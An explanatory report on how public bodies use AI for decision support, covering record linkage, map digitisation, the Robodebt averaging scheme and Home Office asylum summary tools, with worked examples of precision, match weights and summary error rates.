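# AI for gathering information in government decisions, and human accountability for the result

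## Public decisions, the work behind them, and the tools now used

Ministries, local councils, regulators and other public bodies base decisions on written information such as application forms, case files, inspection reports, scientific studies and letters from the public. Before an official can decide, someone has to find that material, read it and work out what it shows. Public bodies now use machine learning for parts of this work. Machine learning is software that derives its rules from examples instead of from a programmer's instructions. Public bodies use it to digitise records, match entries across databases, search and summarise files, sort public comments, rank cases and draft recommendations. This is called decision support, which means using a system to find, organise, summarise or assess information for an official who then decides.

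Much of the argument about decision support is over whether the official actually makes the decision. If the system determines the outcome in practice, the decision has been delegated to it, no matter who signs. Data protection law uses the term "solely automated decision" for one in which no person had a meaningful part.

Governments already use AI widely. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and marked 445 of them as high-impact (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Canada published its first federal register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) counted 409 systems from 42 organisations in the register and found that 86% were for use inside government.

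Departments mostly say they use AI because of the volume of work. A single case file can run to hundreds of pages, and many offices have a queue of them. Entries across the Canadian register repeatedly mention reducing workload and managing backlogs, and Das and colleagues interpret the systems as a response to staff shortages and chronic work pressure. In the United States the shortage is partly deliberate. The White House told agencies in February 2025 to prepare large-scale staff reductions, and in April it told them to speed up their use of AI. Caputo treats the two orders as connected, though they alone do not show that any particular tool took over any particular official's work.

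### Three kinds of decision

In the most familiar kind of public decision, an official applies existing criteria to one person or property, for example to decide whether an applicant qualifies for asylum or a disability benefit, or whether an owner may build an extension. The facts are specific to the case, much of the evidence comes from the applicant, and a mistake affects an identifiable person, who can often appeal.

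A general rule or policy binds everyone within its scope, not a single applicant, and the evidence for it consists of research and public submissions. Caputo gives the example of the recent US revision of the air-quality standard for fine particles (PM2.5), which took three years to change one number. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and it produced a 200-page preamble where the statute asks for a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose.

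Public bodies also have to allocate inspections, staff and money, because they cannot open every parcel or audit every tax return. The Canada Border Services Agency, for example, has a system that scores the risk of low-value courier packages. Such a score affects who gets searched, even though it does not determine guilt and can look like an internal administrative matter. It also affects what the agency can learn afterwards, because an unopened package leaves no record of what was in it.

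### Four stages of the work

Research on how people work with automated machinery offers a way to divide up this work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and acting on it. For a planning application, acquiring means collecting the drawings, the site's history, the flood maps and the neighbours' letters. Analysing means working out which details matter to the case, such as the height of the extension or the substance of the objections. Someone then selects approval, refusal or approval with conditions, and someone issues the notice.

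A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The three researchers used a ten-level scale for the decision-selection stage. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At the fifth, it suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves. At the sixth, it acts unless the person vetoes the option within a limited time. At the highest, it decides and acts without regard to the person.

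Governments generally say that they automate the first two stages and leave the third to people. In its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, the UK Government (2025) tells departments to have people validate any high-risk decision that AI has influenced. For tools that must respond immediately, like chatbots, it calls for human control at other points, such as testing before launch and regular checks of the live service. A stricter arrangement, called human in the loop, requires a person to approve each output before it takes effect. This corresponds roughly to the fifth level of the scale. It gives a person the final decision on the output but does not specify who selects the information used to produce it.

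### From fixed rules to language models

What an official can know about a tool's output depends on how the tool works. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five types, which roughly follow the order in which the technology developed.

The oldest tools are hand-coded. Programmers write the conditions for a benefit into software, as in Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, and the software applies them to each claim. When such systems failed, it was usually because someone had coded a rule wrongly. An expert can read the rules, but that does not make them fair. For example, a rule that refuses anyone who has been out of work for more than six months without a break may exclude women on maternity leave. People disagree about whether fixed rules count as AI. The UK Government's definition, taken from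 the OECD, requires a system to infer from its input how to generate its outputs.

Statistical systems make inferences, and their basic tool is the classifier, a program that assigns each item to a category, often by first giving it a score. Its developers show it many past cases with known outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts the weight on each feature until the scores match those outcomes as well as they can. The classifier then flags new cases that score above some threshold. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, using logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted factors. An auditor can inspect those weights. Rystrøm and colleagues call such systems "glass-box", in contrast to "black-box" systems such as deep neural networks. Black-box systems do better on images and free text, but even experts cannot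 usefully inspect their workings, so auditors have to test their behaviour from outside. Both types can reproduce any inequalities in the past cases.

Two numbers describe how well a classifier does. Precision is the share of flagged items that are right, and recall is the share of relevant items that the classifier flags:

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

recall = correct flags ÷ all relevant items

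Suppose that 100 parcels in 10,000 contain contraband, and that a classifier flags 200 parcels, 80 of them correctly. Its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. Inspectors open 120 parcels that contain no contraband, and 20 parcels that do contain it go through. Raising the threshold for flagging a parcel will usually reduce needless searches but let more contraband through. Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, is a poor guide when the target is rare, because a program that never flagged anything would still classify 99% of these parcels correctly.

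The fourth type is the general-purpose system, and the important example is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can read, summarise and write documents. It computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next, given everything before it; further training makes it follow instructions. An office can use one without building anything, by describing the task in ordinary language. However, an outside company has usually done the training, and the agency cannot inspect it. An agency may also rely on the company's general test results and skip testing on its own task. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly advised that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, which Rystrøm and colleagues attribute to too little testing on the city's own subject matter. They also warn that an LLM's explanation of its answer may not reflect how it reached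 that answer.

An LLM can't use a particular case file unless someone supplies it, which is why many government tools add retrieval. Retrieval means finding passages in a document collection that bear on a question, often so that an LLM can answer from them. In a common design, the software cuts the documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with the question, picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and gives them to the model. The search may miss an important passage, or the model may misreport one that the search found.

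Agentic systems, the last of the five types, are LLMs with access to other software, which lets them carry out a series of steps. Estonia's Bürokratt, once a hand-coded chatbot, is moving in this direction.

Much of the scoring and sorting in government still runs on classifiers rather than LLMs. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of child welfare, the practitioners among the co-authors saw potential in using LLMs to draw out signals and the course of a case from documents, especially compared with risk models that produce a single prediction. The study also found that LLMs on their own cannot replicate caseworkers' decision-making, which involves discussion, procedure and repeated revision.

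### Why analysis runs into decision

Whoever selects the facts helps shape the decision, even when the third stage is left to people. Employment and Social Development Canada uses a system that highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. The officer still decides, but someone, or some set of past cases, determined which details are essential, and an officer with a long queue has little reason to look for the others. Das and colleagues argue that tools for search and summary move the official's discretion from interpreting the material to verifying an interpretation. They based this on the register's descriptions and did not observe officials at work, so it is a plausible reading of how the tools are meant to function, not a measurement of how officials use them.

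Officials can also check a tool's precision more easily than its recall. An official who gets ten highlighted passages can open each one and see whether it is relevant. To find out whether the tool missed any relevant passages, the official would have to read the rest of the file, which the tool was bought to avoid.

There is experimental evidence that the selection of information alone can change a decision, at least when a machine makes it. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which LLMs approved or denied cases under public-policy criteria. The facts of each case and the criteria stayed the same, while the past cases supplied with them varied. The approval rate was 55.1% without past cases. It fell to 44.1% with past cases that favoured approval and were labelled as such, and to 28.7% with past cases that favoured denial and were labelled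 as such.

When the recorded outcome was the same, the model was less likely to approve a case after seeing past cases whose facts favoured approval than after seeing past cases whose facts favoured denial. The gap was about 26 percentage points for a DeepSeek model, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 40, and it ran in the same direction under all nine policies. A second model, Luna, showed a gap of 21 points. The effect was similar in size on cases that human annotators would have approved, so it does not appear to simply correct the model's errors, though this comparison rests on only 39 annotated cases. An official reading the same precedents might well react differently. Still, an agency that adds a "similar past cases" panel to its software cannot assume that the panel is neutral, or that its influence will run in the expected direction.

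### What accountability requires

If the preparation shapes the outcome, it matters who has to answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

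Each part of the definition excludes something often mistaken for accountability. Publishing information is not enough, because nobody in particular has to examine it; Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite that may give a forum the information it needs. Consulting the public beforehand does not count either, because accountability concerns past conduct. Bovens also requires that the actor could face some consequence, since otherwise the actor is only providing information, but the consequence need not be formal. Many ombudsmen cannot impose sanctions but still obtain redress, and having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can be a penalty in itself.

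Under this definition, the software cannot be the actor, so the official who signed the decision or the agency that installed the tool must still explain it. Either can report what a summary contained, but to justify relying on it, they would also need to know how the system chose its material and how often such systems leave out something that matters.

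## Turning scattered records into usable data

Software can search only what it can read, and public bodies keep much of their information on paper, in scanned images, or in databases that different teams built at different times. So the work often starts with turning documents into data and with record linkage, which means deciding which entries in different datasets refer to the same person, place or thing. Mistakes at this stage are easy to overlook later, because an official who looks up a record usually sees the finished entry and not the scan or the separate entries it was built from.

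### Digitising planning records

When an owner in England applies to extend a house, the planning officer needs to know whether special restrictions cover the property. A Conservation Area protects the character of a district. An Article 4 Direction removes the owner's usual right to make certain changes without applying for permission. A Tree Preservation Order protects particular trees or groups of trees. The details are on maps, many of them decades old, and councils hold them in scans, archives and paper files that each one organises differently, according to MHCLG's *Extract* (2026). (MHCLG is the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government.)

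The ministry and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a government team that builds AI tools, developed a tool called Extract to digitise these documents. The Incubator's *Extract evaluation* (2026) estimates that England has 190,000 to 240,000 of them, and that councils have published only 20–25% on the national planning data platform. Digitising one by hand takes 15 minutes to two hours.

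Extract works in four stages, much as a mapping specialist would, and uses AI for the first three. It first finds the map in the document and cuts it out as an image. This step almost always works, unless the document has no map or the map runs over several pages.

Extract then has to place the map, which is harder. It reads printed names, such as those of roads and buildings, to find the right locality, and lines up the shapes of the roads and buildings with a current digital map. In user testing, it could not place a tree map from Stoke-on-Trent that had no road names, addresses or council name. Faded maps are also hard to place, as are rural maps with few landmarks and maps of places that have since changed a lot.

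In the third stage, Extract traces the boundary or marks the individual trees. Dotted lines, hatching and crowded maps can make it fail. One map of the Regent's Canal in London showed two conservation areas along with several colour-coded types of building, and Extract failed to draw the right boundary.

Finally, Extract converts the traced shapes into coordinates, using the position from the second stage. If that position is wrong, every shape ends up in the wrong place, however well Extract traced it. But placing and tracing run independently, so a user can often correct one and keep the other.

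The incubator tested Extract on 413 documents for which there was already a digital record that people had made by hand. For Conservation Areas and Article 4 Directions, a draft counted as good if it overlapped the hand-drawn area by at least 80%, measured like this:

overlap = area inside both outlines ÷ area inside either outline

For Tree Preservation Orders, at least 80% of the trees and zones had to be close to the right place, meaning within 10 metres for a tree and with an overlap of at least 30% for a zone such as a woodland. The table gives estimated success rates as 90% confidence intervals for all such documents in England. Its last two columns show the results of the incubator's three runs of the test set.

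| Document type | Documents tested | Estimated share of good drafts | Good on all three runs | Poor on all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation Area | 211 | 81–89% | 79% | 12% |
| Article 4 Direction | 80 | 40–58% | 39% | 42% |
| Tree Preservation Order | 122 | 58–72% | 56% | 26% |
| All types | 413 | 59–72% | 64% | 22% |

Overall, about two-thirds of drafts should need only minor edits. Extract does best on Conservation Areas because the documents are often recent and their maps resemble modern ones. Article 4 Directions are often older, and some cover open land with few landmarks.

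An 80% overlap is a looser standard than it may sound. A perfectly drawn square shifted sideways by a tenth of its width still scores 82%. If the square is 500 metres across, it is 50 metres out, which is enough to put a row of houses on the wrong side of the boundary. That matters to a planning officer, who usually wants to know about a single house. The incubator meant the threshold to pick out drafts that need little correction, so a draft that passes may still contain errors.

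Extract was also inconsistent on 14% of the test documents, producing a good draft on some runs and a poor one on others. It produced a good draft every time for 64%, but that rate is probably higher than it would be in everyday use, since half of the test documents were for Conservation Areas. Tree Preservation Orders make up roughly nine in ten of the documents in England, so their rate of 56% is a better guide.

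Extract is better at reading text than at placing maps. For Tree Preservation Orders, it recorded the correct date the order was made in 93% of cases. The manual records had the correct date in only 66%, mainly because people had often left the field empty. Extract occasionally picked the wrong date from a document, but the incubator did not see it invent one.

A draft takes about two minutes, compared with up to two hours by hand, according to MHCLG's *Extract is here* (2026), but this comparison leaves out the time spent checking. The *Extract evaluation* found that users needed 5 to 20 minutes to review and correct a good draft, saving 60–80% of the time on such documents. For poor drafts, the incubator assumed no saving. This gave a total saving of 40–55%, or about 260 hours of work instead of 515 for a council with around 600 documents.

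The incubator has low confidence in this estimate because it rests on a small number of users in test conditions. The assumption about poor drafts probably makes the estimate too low, since even poor drafts usually contain something useful. But councils had already digitised every document in the test set, and those they have not yet digitised may be harder.

The incubator concluded that Extract is unsuitable as an automated solution and that users must review and correct its output. The user checks each element against the original and marks it complete before exporting the record. Every planning authority in England has had free access since June 2026, and MHCLG reported 50 active users among them at launch, mostly processing Tree Preservation Orders. Other software can reuse the exported data, possibly including PlanAssist, a prototype for assessing householder applications, so an error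 that the reviewer misses may affect many later decisions.

### Deciding which records belong together

Records about the same person are hard to link when the databases share no identification number. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink* (2021) explains that the UK's courts, prisons and probation services use systems with no consistent identifier for a person. An official preparing a case for sentencing may therefore have to work out whether the John Smith in the court file is the same person as the Jon Smith in the probation database.

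Simple fixed rules for linking records, such as requiring the name and birth date to agree exactly, miss many true matches because people move, marry and use nicknames, and clerks make typing errors. The ministry used to link data for its analysts this way, and they waited up to a year for it. It now uses Splink, open-source software that its staff wrote, and refreshes the analysts' data every week.

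Splink uses a method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. Instead of requiring every field to agree, the method adds up the evidence from each one. It needs two probabilities per field:

m = the probability that the field agrees if both records belong to the same person

u = the probability that the field agrees if they belong to different people

The value of m depends mostly on data quality, and u is a measure of coincidence. The Ministry of Justice's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* gives 0.98 as an example of m for birth dates, which allows for a 2% chance of an error. Among people whose ages span about 30 years there are some 10,000 possible birth dates, so u is about 0.0001. The match weight then compares the two:

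weight if the field agrees = log2(m ÷ u)

weight if the field disagrees = log2((1 − m) ÷ (1 − u))

Each additional point doubles the odds that the records match. The Office for National Statistics' *Overview of data linkage* gives an m of 0.95 and a u of 0.5 for sex, so agreement on sex adds less than one point. Agreement on something rarer adds far more. In the table below, the values for birth date and the u for surname are the ministry's examples, and the others are invented for illustration.

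| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 0.005 | +7.57 | −4.31 |
| Birth date | 0.98 | 0.0001 | +13.26 | −5.64 |
| Postcode | 0.80 | 0.001 | +9.64 | −2.32 |

We also need a starting weight, for how likely a match is before we compare any fields. Suppose that a court wants to find one defendant among 100,000 probation records, and exactly one record is the right one. A record picked at random then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a match, which gives a starting weight of −16.61. The rest is addition:

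total = starting weight + the weights of all the fields

probability of a match = 2^total ÷ (1 + 2^total)

If all three fields agree, the total is 13.86 and the probability is 99.99%. If the defendant has moved and the postcode differs, the total drops to 1.90 and the probability to 79%. If the defendant has not moved but a clerk mistyped the birth date, the total is −5.04 and the probability is 3%.

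The agency has to choose a threshold above which it treats two records as one person. A threshold of 90% would miss both the defendant who moved and the one with the mistyped birth date. Lowering it to 75% would match the records of the defendant who moved, but about one in five similar pairs would belong to two different people. This is the same trade-off between precision and recall as with a classifier.

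Fellegi and Sunter's rule, as Winkler of the US Census Bureau describes it, sorts pairs of records into links, non-links and "possible links", on which the decision is delayed. The rule keeps this last group as small as the permitted error rates allow. A person can then examine the possible links. At the Ministry of Justice, matching is usually automatic, though in some uses Splink shows staff a list of possible matches to choose from.

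False matches often come from values that agree for the wrong reason. Suppose two different people have the same surname, and staff entered 1 January 1980 for both because nobody knew their birth dates. The formula adds 13.26 points for the matching dates, although they are no evidence that the records belong to the same person. Even with different postcodes, the pair gets a match probability of 79%, compared with 0.04% without the birth date. If both postcodes are recorded as "unknown" and the software counts that as agreement too, the probability rises to 99.99%. The Ministry of Justice (2026), which uses Splink, says its staff look for placeholder birth dates and "unknown" postcodes, among other things, when they add a new dataset.

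The method also assumes that the fields are independent, given whether the records match. Twins violate this assumption. They share a birth date, usually a surname and, if they live together, a postcode, so our three-field model would assign a probability close to 1 that they are the same person. First names would normally separate them, and real models use more fields.

Large databases are also difficult to link because there are too many pairs of records to compare. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* lists 19.6 million records in one magistrates' court database and 2.4 million in the probation database. Comparing every record in one with every record in the other would take 47 trillion comparisons. Splink therefore scores only pairs that pass a "blocking" rule, such as having the same birth date, so it misses any true match that fails every such rule.

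After scoring, the software groups linked records into clusters. If record A links to B and B links to C, it treats all three as belonging to the same person, even if A and C have little in common. A single false link can therefore merge the histories of two people. The Ministry of Justice tracks cluster sizes over time because unexpectedly large clusters can indicate a problem in the source data.

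How much a linking error matters depends on how the links are used. A few wrong links may make little difference to a study of how long cases take. But courts also use Splink to find a defendant's probation records before sentencing. A pilot in Essex uses it to find the police identification numbers of people on probation, so the police can check each day whether any have been arrested. A false match could attach a stranger's record to a defendant, and a missed match could leave out a relevant one. The ministry gives its analysts links at three different thresholds, and says operational uses usually need tighter thresholds and more manual review.

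Splink's error rate is hard to determine. Staff label samples of record pairs by hand, but the Ministry of Justice uses these labels only as a rough guide, because a person comparing two records cannot be sure whether they match. It gives no overall error rate. The ministry believes Splink makes fewer errors than earlier approaches, but acknowledges that accuracy may vary between groups, for instance if clerks misspell some groups' names more often or leave more of their fields blank.

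### When correct data give a wrong answer

Even when records are digitised and linked correctly, the combined data can mislead, because two databases may hold similar-looking figures that measure different things. This happened on a very large scale in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits from 2015 to 2019. The scheme used rule-based data matching, not machine learning.

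The welfare agency had records of the income each recipient had declared for each fortnight. The tax office had only the total that each employer reported paying them over a period that could be the whole financial year. By law, a person's benefit depended on their actual income in each fortnight.

*RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the overview from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), including how the calculation worked. When the two sets of figures disagreed, the agency told the recipient to go online and explain. If the recipient did not respond, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period and treated the average as the person's income in each one. Wherever the average was high enough to reduce the benefit, the system recorded an overpayment.

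Here is how that creates a false debt. A worker earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the first half of the year, 26,000 dollars in total, then loses the job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights. The worker claims benefit only in the second half and truthfully declares no income. In this example, the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above 200 dollars. These figures are simplified and are not the real Australian rates. The employer has given the whole year as the period of employment, so the system divides 26,000 dollars by 26 fortnights.

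| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | none claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | none claimed | $100 |
| Supposed overpayment | none | $400 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayment comes to 5,200 dollars, and the scheme's 10% penalty would bring it to 5,720, but the worker owes nothing. Both databases identify the same worker, and every figure in them is correct except the employer's dates, which are vague.

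Someone who earned 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of the year, and concealed it while claiming benefit for 13 of those fortnights, really would owe 5,200 dollars. The annual total is the same for both people, so it cannot distinguish them. It is only a reason to look into a case, which is how the agency used it before Robodebt. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for more precise pay information. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), they seldom used averages, and when they did, it was usually by agreement with the recipient and with other evidence that the average would be reliable.

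Under Robodebt, the recipient had to supply the missing evidence, sometimes for work done five years earlier. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, and some of the later letters went to old addresses. Other recipients logged in and confirmed the annual total because it was right, with no warning that the system would then average it. The scheme also had ordinary linkage errors. When the software failed to match an employer's name across the two sources, it could count the same earnings twice.

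The agency had evidence of the problem before it started. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated manually, as the Attorney-General's Department notes. Averaging therefore hardly ever gave the right figure, though some people would still have owed a different amount.

The original plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. After a limited release that ended with around 1,000 recipients, the agency began sending 20,000 notifications a week in September 2016, about as many as the files its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online system, had debts based on averaging, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. Most of the reviews came later. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response*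 (2023) cites an inquiry exhibit listing 220,439 reviews in the first online phase, 681,292 in the phase that began in early 2017, and 247,459 in the phase that began in October 2018.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed debts of at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about 751 million dollars from 381,000 of them. Reports at the time of the findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, such as Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*, put the number of people higher, at 526,000. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save 1.7 billion dollars, but the same article reports that the scheme cost 565.2 million. The Royal Commission, which also examined the responsibility of ministers and officials,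 recommended that the tax office and the welfare agency review their joint data-matching programs and properly document every step.

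## Searching and summarising documents for a case officer

Record linkage works on information that fits into fields, such as a birth date or an income, but most of what a case officer reads is prose. In the UK, the transcript of an asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), and the caseworker also has to consult notes on conditions in the applicant's country. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, now has one AI tool that summarises the transcripts and another that searches the country notes. How far a caseworker can rely on these tools depends partly on how they condense many documents into a few paragraphs.

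### From a case file to an answer

Retrieval software first splits the documents into passages, often of a few hundred words each. If an applicant gives a date in answer 14 and corrects it in answer 61, the two answers may end up in different passages, and a search can return the first without the second. Designers often let neighbouring passages overlap, but that doesn't help when the two answers are 20 pages apart.

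Search tools can represent the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers. Comparing these lists works well for finding paraphrases but less well for finding exact items, such as a case number or a village name, so many tools also keep an ordinary word index.

To rank the passages against the officer's question, the software often uses a measure called cosine similarity. To calculate it, the software multiplies the two lists together number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the lengths of the lists:

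similarity = (q1 × p1 + q2 × p2 + ...) ÷ (length of q × length of p)

Here q is the question's list, p is the passage's list, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the officer asks whether a woman can get police protection in a certain country, and the question's list is (0.8, 0.6).

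| Passage | List | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The law allows women to apply for protection orders | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Police in the main cities have domestic violence units | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.80 |
| Rural officers often send women back to their families | (0.0, 1.0) | 0.60 |

If the tool passes on only the top two passages, the answer will leave out the third, which matters most to an applicant from a village. The score measures how closely a passage matches the wording and subject of the question, not how much it matters to the case. Passing on more passages would help, but it would also give the model more irrelevant text. The risk of missing something relevant also grows when an answer depends on several passages. If a search finds each relevant passage 90% of the time, and the misses are independent, it will find all of five relevant passages only 59% of the time.

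Next, the software puts together a prompt, which contains the designers' instructions, the question and the selected passages. To summarise a single transcript, a tool can skip the search and supply the whole document, since 50 pages fit into the input of most recent models. The instructions then largely determine what counts as important. The Home Office has refused to disclose the ones it uses for summaries, according to Open Rights Group's *Digital Privacy*. (Open Rights Group is a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions.)

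Finally, the model writes its answer. It usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same transcript can produce different summaries on different runs. The answer is new text, not a set of extracts, so the model can misreport passages even when it has been given the right ones.

### Faults in a summary

The table shows four faults, using an invented asylum interview.

| Fault | What the applicant said | What the summary contains |
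|---|---|---|
| Omission | Two men threatened her in May, and her brother-in-law beat her in June | Two men threatened her in May |
| Invention | She went to the police | She went to the police, who took a statement |
| Lost qualification | She thinks the men were from a militia, but saw no badges | The men were from a militia |
| Missing source reference | She described the threat in answers 22 and 57 | The threat, without the answer numbers |

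Leaving a qualification out of a summary can do particular harm in an asylum case, where much depends on whether the caseworker believes the applicant. A caseworker who reads in the summary that the men were from a militia, and later reads that the applicant saw no badges, may think she contradicted herself.

AI can also invent sources. *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (Betty de G., 2026) reported that the Home Office had refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child on the basis of an official note that supposedly described their return as safe. A senior judge found that the note had probably never existed. The judge suggested that the information may have come from AI, according to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use*, but did not identify a tool, so the case is not evidence against the Home Office's own search assistant.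 In another case in 2026, a senior prosecutor appearing in the High Court cited a ruling that did not exist. It probably came from an AI-generated summary shown during an internet search, according to UA.News' *CPS prosecutor cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court*, which relays a *Guardian* report. The court said that the citation had not affected the outcome.

For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved in the governance or use of AI in the UK public sector. One described a near miss in which a social worker had Microsoft's Copilot assistant summarise an assessment and found that it "called out something completely different". If she had not read it, the interviewee said, the client might not have received the right care plan. This is a single second-hand account, so it does not show how often such mistakes happen. The social worker could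 catch this one because the summary contained something that did not match the assessment.

An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because it leaves no sentence to check. The caseworker can check a false statement quickly if the summary gives the number of the answer it came from, and otherwise has to search for it. But if the summary leaves out a beating described on page 37, the caseworker will find out only by reading page 37, and has no reason to pick that page over any other. The applicant would probably spot the gap at once, but Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that applicants do not see the summaries.

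Every summary leaves things out. This is a problem here because the model selects which facts to treat as important, often before the caseworker has formed a view of the case. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that the risk of misinterpretation is higher when the applicant's first language is not English.

A model can also report each fact very reliably and still produce many faulty summaries. Suppose an interview contains 20 facts that bear on the claim, and the model has a 98% chance of reporting each one correctly. If the errors are independent, the chance that it reports all 20 correctly is 0.98^20, or 67%, so about a third of summaries would have at least one of these facts missing or wrong. At 99.5% per fact, about a tenth still would.

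### What the Home Office pilots measured

The Home Office tried out its two tools in 2024. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) uses an LLM to summarise interview transcripts. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat-based assistant that finds and summarises the country notes relevant to a query, as the minister then responsible told Parliament in a written answer (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). The notes condense longer reports, so APS summarises material that has already been summarised.

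In each pilot, some caseworkers used the tool and a comparison group worked without it. Both groups logged information about each case they handled.

| | ACS | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
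| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

ACS cut the time spent reviewing a transcript by 32%, so the average must have been about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. APS saved around 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when the caseworker wrote the decision.

Technical specialists read every ACS summary before a caseworker could use it, and withdrew 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. The 23 minutes saved do not include the specialists' time. More importantly, the pilot could not show what happens when a caseworker receives a bad summary, because the specialists had removed the ones they found.

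The Home Office also found no effect, good or bad, on the quality of decisions. It scored a sample of decisions from both groups with Calibre, its usual quality assurance tool, and similar proportions passed. It did not publish the size of the sample, and a small one would reveal only a large effect. Calibre scores are also not very reliable. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, Tuckett (2026), reports that inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory, while the Home Office's analysis gave 62% for the same period. The inspectors could not reconcile the two figures.

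Critics often quote the finding that 23% of ACS users were not fully confident in the summaries. This was about six people in a survey of 26. In the same survey, 77% felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The Home Office ran a second survey after the later phase, but only six people replied and it excluded their responses. Some caseworkers said they saved little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

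APS provided references, and users found its information and references sufficient for 82% of their queries. Of the 39 survey respondents, 79% were confident that APS represented the country notes accurately, and two (5%) were not.

These findings rely on what caseworkers reported about their own work, and they knew whether they had the tool. The Home Office also picked units that were available, which may not be typical. Its evaluation acknowledges these weaknesses, and recommends fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout and evaluating them again afterwards on a larger scale. The pilots are reasonable evidence that caseworkers get through a transcript faster with a checked summary, but much weaker evidence that their decisions stay as good.

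### Checks after the rollout

APS reached all asylum decision-making units by July 2025. Tuckett found that its effectiveness and reliability varied. In a survey that summer, 95 of 252 caseworkers said they had used it. The survey also asked whether the AI tools they had used, not only APS, gave accurate and relevant information. Of the 138 to whom the question applied, 52% agreed and 15% disagreed. These results are less favourable than those of the pilot survey, though the questions were different.

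The survey also found 38 caseworkers who had used other AI tools. Inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although the Home Office does not permit Copilot for either purpose. Managers said they had dealt with these cases. An interviewee in Lyu and colleagues' study said councils have the same problem, and put the number of council users of ChatGPT at more than a thousand a month. Pilots of approved tools will not detect errors caused by unapproved use.

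ACS became operational on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, Norris had answered a question about error rates by repeating the 9% and the 23% from the pilot. In October, after a six-month investigation, Open Rights Group published newer figures. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found that Home Office specialists had checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July, and that the error rate was higher than in the pilot. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, and has commissioned a legal opinion that the department's use of them is probably unlawful. But the group's evidence came from the government, through parliamentary answers, two ministerial letters and replies to freedom of information requests.

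The error rate comes from one of those freedom of information replies, which Illingworth describes. The specialists checked 203 summaries, passed 139 and failed 45, or 22%. The other 19 were presumably flagged for another look. Summaries that fail or are flagged go to a second review, and of the 56 that had been through one, 30 failed, which is 15% of the 203. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Open Rights Group quotes both percentages. If the second reviewers were right to clear the other 26, 15% is the better estimate.

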